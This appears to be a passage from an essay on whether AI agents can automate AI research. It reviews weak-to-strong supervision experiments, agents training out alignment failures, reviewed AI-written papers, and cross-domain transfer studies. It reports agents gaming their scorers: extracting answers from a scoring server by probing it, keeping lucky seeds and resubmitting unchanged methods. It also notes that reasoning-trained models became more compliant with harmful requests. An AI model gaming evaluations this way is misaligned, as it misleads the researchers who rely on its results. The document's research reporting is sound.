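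These agents had more support than those in RSI Arena. People had built a system that ran the jobs, stored the results and recovered from crashes, and had improved it after watching earlier agents struggle. They also supplied starter code that scored 36.4 on the visible tests without any research. The agents' own work raised the score from there to the mid-60s.

### Why the loop is not closed

As in Karpathy's loop, none of these agents trained its own successor. NVIDIA's much smaller model would probably make a poor replacement for GPT-6 Astra. Yu and colleagues ran their system on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is about the same size as the model in RSI Arena, and found that it performed poorly.

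The agents also relied on data that would be harder to find when training a frontier model. People had written some of the public data, and stronger models had produced much of the rest, including the worked reasoning that the four Claude agents preferred. A small model can improve a great deal by imitating a larger one, but a frontier model has few better models to imitate, so agents training its successor would have to create much of the data themselves. Where answers can be checked, one way to do this is to keep only the correct ones, as GLM-5.3 did with mathematics.

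All of the base models had also been pretrained before the agents began, and a model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. Good post-training draws on this knowledge, which helps explain why a few GPU-hours could turn NVIDIA's base model into a decent assistant. We can't tell from this result whether agents could make a better base model at the scale of the models they run on.

A newer project tries to teach a model to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many runnable post-training tasks and collect records of agents working on them, which can serve as training data. A model trained on these records could then train its own next version. Comparing how well the two versions train models would directly test L3, verified improver gain.

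## Scored and open-ended research by the same model

All the agents described so far worked on problems that a benchmark could measure, even in RSI Arena, where nobody told them which benchmarks would count. Much of AI research can't be scored this way. For example, a researcher who asks why models fail in unfamiliar situations has to decide what would count as an answer.

Researchers have given Claude agents both scored and open-ended problems. In two projects from Anthropic, a computer scored every attempt, and the agents' best methods beat those of human researchers. In a third project, led from Princeton University, agents had to answer an open question and write a paper about it, and experts rejected both papers they produced. The later Anthropic project and the Princeton one used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a better model can't explain the difference in their results.

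### A weak teacher and a strong student

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. One problem they face is how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem in which a weak model replaces the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task without learning the mistakes.

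In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered, much like the gap measure in RSI Arena. A method scores 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would when trained on correct labels.

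Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees. Each agent could share findings and code with the others and submit predictions to a scoring server any number of times.

People had little influence on the research, but they did give each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much each training example counts. This helped a lot. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human result. A fixed workflow made the agents perform worse, because it stopped them from testing an idea with little compute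 before committing to a full training run.

One of the agents' methods recovered 0.78 of the gap. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong by comparing the label with the answer the untrained student leans towards. It then corrects the doubtful labels, trains the student on the resulting labels, and repeats the estimate using the trained student's answers.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without learning anything from the teacher. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it. On a task of judging whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs against tests. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose.

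None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers patched the system. Anthropic says it disqualified the hacks it detected. The 0.97 figure is still somewhat inflated, because the agents could check their test scores an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set.

### The same methods on new data and a larger model

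Wen and colleagues then used two of the best methods from the chat task to train students on mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result on code. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relies on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much poorer for code.

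This is good evidence that a research method can work in a new domain, although the result for code shows how much of its benefit can be lost. The researchers tested each student model in the domain it was trained on, so the results are not evidence that a model can transfer what it learns from one domain to another.

The researchers tested one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies the method as the label-correcting one that had recovered 0.78. The method that recovered 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale.

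The label-correcting method failed because Sonnet 4's initial leanings on the production data were too weak to show which labels were wrong. Wen and colleagues suspect they could have drawn out stronger leanings, since they only asked the model to answer A or B without reasoning first. But they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models where the agents found them.

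In mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the researchers' out-of-distribution tests, which used harder questions from the same subject. Because such tests can miss a method's dependence on those patterns, Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

### Ten kinds of bad behaviour

The later project used several benchmarks at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Opus 4.8 agents try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

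Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It then began a new session with notes on what it had tried. The agents could also read each other's results.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share *c* of the distance to a perfect score that the method had closed. They combined these shares in a geometric mean:

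$$G=(c_1\times c_2\times\dots\times c_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. An automatic check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Another check blocked methods that copied a stronger model's answers, a common practice in post-training.

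For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour, the selected methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is the stricter test, because Chen and colleagues had used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods.

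When the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. The paper's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which already have benchmarks.

The agents cheated less than in the earlier project. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. The stricter setup probably helped. The agents never saw the test questions, and another model read their code before each run.

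Chen and colleagues also had an agent improve a model slightly stronger than itself, as recursive self-improvement would require. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because the agent was optimising for the Petri score, this is weaker evidence of generalisation than the main results. The training targeted the model's behaviour rather than its research skill, so the experiment does not demonstrate recursive self-improvement.

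### Human researchers with one attempt each

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers to propose their own methods. The researchers had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

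Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while an agent could find out within the hour that its method had failed and try again. The agents also had more chances than the humans to score well by luck. Their result is the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it, as it does the best of many edits in *autoresearch*.

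On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. The people who proposed the ideas were specialists in the subject, so the result suggests that a single untested idea is a poor guide to what a researcher can do. It would have been fairer to give them the same scoring system and several days.

Chen and colleagues instead think the results support a division of labour, in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. Agents may not need people to choose the starting point. They did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

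### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An Opus 4.8 agent worked on each question and wrote its own paper, which an author of the original then reviewed. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, because the original paper is unpublished, and the reviewer has already spent months on the question.

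One question was whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits, such as formality or caution, and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The alarm should use something specific to this kind of model and go off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse.

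Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own thinking, and separate credit for graphics processors. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines without help, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. They also produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers.

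On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits scored 2 and the paper on the alarm scored 1. Both reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were sensible and resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they had to decide which ideas deserved more work.

The agent working on personality planned to explore for 42 hours but stopped after five, when the first of three methods showed some promise. A later experiment overturned the main claim of its paper. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, mostly because of small or artificial tests. It then concluded that no alarm of the required kind could work and wrote a paper saying so. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

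Each agent used less than half of its credit. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its automated reviewer rejected the paper again.

That reviewer was a second agent that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it mentioned many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the two research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither looked for a better approach, though both had time and money left.

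Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness, Codex. Unlike the Opus agent, this one spent its $3,000 budget too quickly. The money ran out in just over two days and went mostly on trying out different hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments or writing. The agent did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed, while the Opus agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. The two agents otherwise failed in similar ways, and Kirgis and colleagues found no original contribution.

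After some pilot runs, they also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve their harness. Fable made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. The outer agent in AIDE² did find useful changes to a harness, but it could test each change on a fixed set of tasks and discard those that didn't help.

### How much difference the score makes

These agents seem to do good research only when they have a score. A plausible reason is that they then have fewer decisions to make. In the project on bad behaviour, the scores quickly showed which methods had failed, and researchers could select the best of many attempts. The harness also kept the agents working until time ran out or progress stopped. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves which methods had failed, which attempt was best and when to stop, and they decided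 badly. Their automated reviewer was a poor substitute for a score because its verdict was always "reject", so it couldn't show which draft was better.

Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. That can only work if someone can sort the good ideas from the bad with little effort.

But the projects differed in other ways, and two papers are a very small sample. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The low scores are more informative than the number of failures, because neither paper came close to acceptance.

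The harness may explain part of the difference. The agents in Chen and colleagues' project started a fresh session for every method, so they never had to keep track of six days of work. They also had a shared survey of earlier research. Without that survey, their score on agreeing with false beliefs fell from 29% to 21%, though each figure comes from a single run. The shadow evaluations used OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with a bug that forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other. The agent lost some of its context at each restart.

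Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, includes an outside expert's view that a stricter harness would solve some of the problems. The run with Codex makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused all of them, but Codex is also a general-purpose harness, and Kirgis and colleagues spent less time adapting it.

Lack of money is a less likely explanation. At about $4 an hour in model fees, five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, less than a third of the credit each agent had in the shadow evaluations.

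The standard of success may matter most. Chen and colleagues counted a method as successful if it improved the model's behaviour, whether or not it was original. Of the agents' methods for reducing the model's agreement with false beliefs, 98% were versions of one established technique. A NeurIPS paper needs a new contribution and a convincing explanation, and the conference rejects most submissions.

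The agent in the alarm paper proposed a simple alarm that beat two published methods on artificial data, which Nguyen called the only respectable result in the paper. If the task had been to beat those two methods on that data, the run might have counted as a success. But the alarm closely resembled earlier work, and the agent had written its own version of one of the competing methods instead of using the public code. On real data, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

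Researchers could isolate the effect of a score by giving two groups of agents the same question, harness and budget, but letting only one group use a scoring server. The same experts would then judge both sets of results without knowing which group had produced them. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

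Larger projects have found similar weaknesses. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which 936 agents, about two thirds of them running on Claude models, each wrote a study. People chose the broad topics, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of recent human preprints. In a blind comparison, the agents' studies scored higher on rigour and clarity. Preprints don't have to pass peer review, so NeurIPS's high standards can't explain the shortage of new ideas here.

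Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, but that result may not be typical of open-ended research. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, the researchers tested 135 papers by nine agents and found integrity defects in 114. None of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set.

How much these weaknesses would slow AI development depends on how much of it can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of them expect agents to speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, but don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement.

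### Scoring performance on unknown tasks

Research on generalisation is hard to score because it aims for good performance on tasks that nobody has specified yet. Once such a task becomes a benchmark, an agent can select methods that suit that particular task. So researchers have to use a substitute, such as training a model in some domains and testing it in others.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a good substitute is possible when the tasks are similar. Optimising several benchmarks from different sources improved results on an unseen one. But the unseen benchmark measured the same kind of bad behaviour as the others, so it was much more similar to them than legal advice is to mathematics. The weak-to-strong methods had to work across less similar tasks, and they became less reliable as they moved from chat to code and then to a production model.

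Suppose a developer lets the agents use ten domains during the search and tests the winning method on ten others. If the method fails and the agents use those results to improve it, the second ten are no longer held out. The developer then needs new domains for the next test, and each needs somebody who knows the field well enough to build a fair scorer. Such tests would also take far longer than the half-hour runs that let agents try 150 methods, especially if the results have to hold for large models.

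Someone also has to decide which domains are a fair sample of future tasks, and whether a poor result is due to a bad method or a bad test. The reviewers criticised the agents' papers for similar decisions about which traits and datasets to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect. A training method that generalises only to the kinds of task its developers thought to test would score well on all their tests.

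Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong research will eventually help with problems that are hard to score. If agents found a method that worked across domains, developers could use it to train models to judge work such as planning a research project. The method would have to carry over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. That is a much larger step than moving from chat to code, where the best method lost half its effect.

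## Whether gains in one domain spread to others

The weak-to-strong researchers tested whether methods carry over to new domains. Since 2025, several groups have instead tested whether a model's gains carry over, by training it in one domain and measuring its performance in others. They mostly used small open models and trained them on mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

### Training on mathematics alone

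Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, after removing the wrong ones. They trained the other by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives average accuracy on three groups of four tests each.

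| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The published table gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all three averages, while imitation substantially reduced performance on non-reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 models that other developers had released.

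Most of the apparent transfer to other reasoning comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and to 68.6 with imitation. Without ACPBench, the average gain falls from 21 points to 10 for reinforcement learning and from 15 to 1 for imitation. Base models often score badly because they don't answer in the expected format, as in RSI Arena, so a 55-point jump may have little to do with planning.

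The same test distorts the paper's summary measure, the Transferability Index:

$$\text{TI}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}}$$

Here Δ*R* is the average gain on a group of tests, with each gain taken as a fraction of the base model's score. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions without long reasoning, gained under 5 points in mathematics. Its index for other reasoning was 741.5, against 79.6 for the reinforcement-learning model, because its relative gain on ACPBench was very large and the index divides by the relative gain in mathematics, which was small.

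### Longer training changes the result

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the imitation experiment with the same base model and about 20,000 solved problems. They also found little transfer after one pass through the data, but they continued for eight passes. Scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they started, rising from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions. So at least some of the earlier failure came from stopping training too soon.

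Transfer also ran from programming to mathematics. A copy trained only on programming solutions scored 60.3% on the mathematics contest AIME 2024, compared with 66.0% for the copy trained on mathematics and 14.7% for the base model. Even training on solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game, raised the contest score to 41.7% and the programming score by 6 points. Ren and colleagues think the transfer comes from habits such as checking a step and backing out of a dead end. Smaller models gained less from the same solutions, and sometimes just wrote longer answers.

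If that explanation is right, a model can learn these habits once, from almost any source, and apply them to knowledge it already has. That would be real and very useful transfer, but training in a second and third domain might add little.

These habits also made the models less safe. After training on long reasoning, they complied with more harmful requests, sometimes after concluding that the answer was "for educational purposes". The increase was much smaller when the solutions left out the reasoning. A developer who tested only mathematics, or only the useful kinds of transfer, would have missed this change.

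*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found another unfairness in the original comparison. A model makes many attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, but in imitation training it is usually shown only one correct solution. When a 7-billion-weight model was trained to imitate as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, it did as well as the model trained by reinforcement learning on twelve tests outside mathematics. About 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, and including them helped. Larger sets of attempts also covered more of the rarer solution methods, which the researchers believe is why models trained on them generalise better.

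Training on the best imitation set worked slightly better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of that set came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. This kind of imitation therefore passes on what reinforcement learning found, and doesn't remove the need for it.

Answer formats are a problem here too. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test where guessing gives about 10%, the base model scored 9.2%, one of the imitation models 1.1%, and the reinforcement-learning model 45.7%. A score of 1.1% can't be a measure of knowledge, so the scorer presumably couldn't read many of the answers. Some of the reinforcement-learning model's 36-point gain over the base model is therefore probably better formatting. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that even ten examples with corrupted content can improve reasoning scores substantially.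 It describes the evidence on whether imitation teaches reasoning as mixed.

### Which domains help which

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains by using reinforcement learning to train models on one domain at a time. They used 3,000 problems from each domain and models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

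Models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained in other domains. They improved very little at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) unless they trained on those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had seen so much mathematics, code and science in pretraining that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the pretraining.

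Even the favoured domains gained mainly on their easier tests. Scores on hard contest problems in mathematics and programming rose much less without training in the same domain. Logic is the clearest example of a skill that models didn't gain from training in other domains. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, a 7-billion-weight model trained on all six domains scored 39.4. Three models of the same size, trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1.0 or less.

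When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on harder mathematics problems, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. An automated research agent that tracked only the mathematics score would keep the harder training set, even though it made the model worse at programming.

Studies differ on which domains help which. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used domains similar to those in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but smaller models and 1,000 problems per domain. Training on tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, although simulation had needed its own data in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0 points, and mathematics was among the least useful domains to train on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds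 for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics was the most useful of its four domains to train on and helped all three others, while writing database queries gained little from training on any other domain. That paper compares guaranteed minimum accuracies instead of measured ones, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a developer would be unwise to rely on other teams' results about which domains help which.

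Yang and colleagues propose a way to estimate transfer while training is under way. The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which a change to the weights θ would most increase the error on domain *i*, so training takes a small step of size η the opposite way. The effect of that step on the error *L* in another domain *j* is approximately

$$L_j(\theta-\eta g_i)\approx L_j(\theta)-\eta\,(g_i\cdot g_j)$$

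If the gradients for two domains point in similar directions, practice in one reduces the error in the other, while opposing gradients mean that it increases the error. The method gives more training time to domains whose gradients agree with the rest. It raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points over other schedules and took less than 1% more time. The gain is small, but a research agent could also use gradient agreement to decide what a model should practise next.

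### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Transfer looks weaker for agents, which have to act as well as answer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small agents, each in one of five environments: a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They then tested each agent in the other four.

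| Model | Average gain where trained | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 50.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 7 billion weights | 41.5 points | 3.4 points |

The averages hide some losses. Practice in the grid world cut the 7-billion-weight agent's score in the web shop from 28.6 to 10.3.

These results allow a rough estimate of *t*, the share of the remaining gap that training in one other domain closes. If the gap is measured to a perfect score, *t* averages about 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.08 for the larger one. Values for individual pairs of domains range from −0.26 to 0.40, so the averages are poor predictors of *t* for any particular pair. The estimate also covers only the first domain of training, so it can't show whether *t* rises or falls as more domains are added.

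The design of a training environment may affect how well an agent generalises to other domains. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents generalised better after training in environments that gave them more information to process and required more planning. Adding a few irrelevant details to what the agent saw, without changing the task, also helped. An agent that builds environments could add such details with little extra work.

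### From checkable answers to conversation

Sceptics expect gains to stay in domains where a computer can score success. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested part of this claim with a 4-billion-weight base model and 5,000 training prompts. They trained some copies on mathematics, scored by an automatic answer checker, and others on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people would prefer. The table gives averages over several tests in each field.

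| Training | Mathematics and science | Code | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 51 | 15 |
| Mathematics with an answer checker | 45 | 72 | 47 |
| Chat with a reward model | 46 | 69 | 70 |

Training on checkable problems also improved conversation, but only to a limited extent. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 48. Reaching 70 required chat prompts and a reward model, and therefore a large set of human preferences. A separate language model judged the conversations, so part of the gain may come from the two models favouring similar responses, although most of the gap remained after a correction for length and formatting.

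Chat practice, which has no correct answers, improved performance in mathematics as much as mathematics practice did. Yin and colleagues checked one set of problems and found fewer reasoning errors, so better formatting doesn't explain the improvement. About 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain. Since such different kinds of practice had the same effect so quickly, each most likely teaches the base model to use abilities it already has. In the worked example of transfer, this would correspond to the path where *t* starts high and shrinks with each further domain.

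All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models transfer more, which is a reason to expect better results at the frontier. But frontier models have already made the easy gains, so they may have less room to improve.

### A common factor in benchmark scores

For frontier models, outsiders have mostly test scores to go on. The research institute Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It borrows a method from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers still need comparable marks. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

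$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. A statistical procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

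For example, the original ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of about 145 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should get 25% and a model at 150 should get 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the expected score rises only from 39% to 59% over the same range.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single number summarises a model's scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension, general capability, dominates the scores. "Claudiness" is the main pattern that remains after removing that dimension.

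The common factor would appear even if gains in one domain did not transfer to others, so it is not evidence of transfer. A developer might have separate teams for law, code and mathematics, each building training environments for its own subject. Even if nothing learned in one subject helped in the others, each new model would be better than the last at all three, and a statistician would find one strong general factor. Larger models and better pretraining data produce the same pattern. Separating transfer from parallel effort requires leaving a domain out of training, as the small experiments did.

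### The index as a check on acceleration

The index can test a different part of the argument. If automated research were already greatly speeding up progress across domains, the best score should be climbing more steeply. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting such accelerations as one of the index's uses.

Progress clearly accelerated once, in April 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering.

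Since then, growth has looked steady. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5, which came out thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year. A two-point error in Astra's score would put the rate between 14 and 18, so the difference from the earlier trend is too small to mean much. The index did not jump a second time, although agents took on much more of the work of AI development over those months.

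The steady trend in the index is evidence against a large effect so far, though not very precise evidence. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 130 to 140. It also points out that the choice of benchmarks depends on the models, since people write tests around what current models can nearly do. The trend would also look steady if agents' work were making up for progress becoming harder.

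### Uneven progress

An index of general capability can rise while particular fields lag far behind. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's capability in each field by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated horizons of roughly one to three hours for software, contest mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, computer use lags the other fields by about two years.

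Parallel growth at such different levels could come from transfer or from developers working on both at once. Tesla's self-driving software, which METR also included, improved much more slowly. Cars run on separate models, so this isn't evidence about transfer within a model, but it shows that rapid progress in language models doesn't automatically spread to fields that use other systems. METR treats the individual estimates as noisy, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

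The gap between people and AI models on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, narrowed quickly in 2026. The benchmark consists of interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. The best model scored 0.50% in March. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September in the foundation's standard harness.

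On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% in another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long session. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score should be used for comparisons with other models. The 37-point difference comes from the code around the model. Astra could evidently work out nearly all of the games, but it missed more than a third of the possible score in the standard harness, perhaps because it lost track of what it had already learned.

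A low score in a new domain can therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that its harness limits it. An agent can rewrite a harness in days, as AIDE² did, but a missing ability may need a long training run. The rise from 0.50% in March to 99.9% in September may not be due to better models alone, because the older model might also have scored higher with a better harness.

Even the rise to 62.7% doesn't show whether the ability came from other domains, because two different causes would produce the same score. Models may have become better at exploring unfamiliar situations in general, or developers may have trained them on many similar games once the benchmark became famous.

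### Solving domains by working on them

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Tülu 3 training data that many agents in RSI Arena used, thinks that gains in a domain usually come from targeted work. "AI researchers solve domains when we focus on them, not really by accident," he writes in *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay in Interconnects. He argues that popular benchmarks are training goals for the large laboratories, which don't train on the test questions but pay thousands to millions of dollars for data that look practically identical.

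Lambert accepts that generalisation sometimes happens. In Tülu 3, a small set of instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved mathematics. But he calls this a lucky find and doubts that anyone can pursue such effects systematically. He also thought that reinforcement learning suited domains already covered in pretraining, and that entirely new ones remained an open research problem. Cheng and colleagues' results, published around the same time, fit that view well. Yang and colleagues deliberately looked for transfer using a gradient method and found a little, which is a modest counterexample to Lambert's doubt about pursuing it systematically.

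The best reply is that, even if nearly all of this is true, gains could become broad without any transfer between domains. If models improve in a domain when researchers focus on it, and agents can do that research, a developer could send agents to a thousand domains at once and train one model on everything they built. In response to Lambert's claim that research depends on messy work with data, a commenter on his essay makes the related point that AI researchers good enough to replace people would take over that work too.

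The experiments give this reply some support. In Cheng and colleagues' study, a model trained on all six domains together matched the specialist model in each domain and sometimes beat it, so the domains barely interfered with one another. Yang and colleagues found that an even mixture of domains beat each single-domain curriculum on every target. Mixed training also gave Xi and colleagues' agents the best overall balance. Building many environments may not cost much either, at least if they are simple. *AutoEnv* (2025) describes a system that generates small game-like worlds for about $4 each.

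Results from six domains may not hold for a thousand, and Cheng and colleagues warn that interference could grow as developers add more. *AutoEnv* tested eight methods for improving an agent on 36 generated worlds and found that the benefit of any single method shrank quickly as the number of worlds increased. Different worlds needed different methods. An automated researcher could choose a method for each world, but it would then have to do real research in every domain, which would take more work than generating an environment.

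A model trained on several domains can still lag behind rivals outside them. On two tests outside the six training domains, Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model scored 35.8 and 18.6, slightly below a rival trained mostly on science (39.6 and 19.8), even though it was far ahead on the domains it was trained on. The 32-billion-weight version led its rivals on both tests, narrowly on one and clearly on the other, so scale may help.

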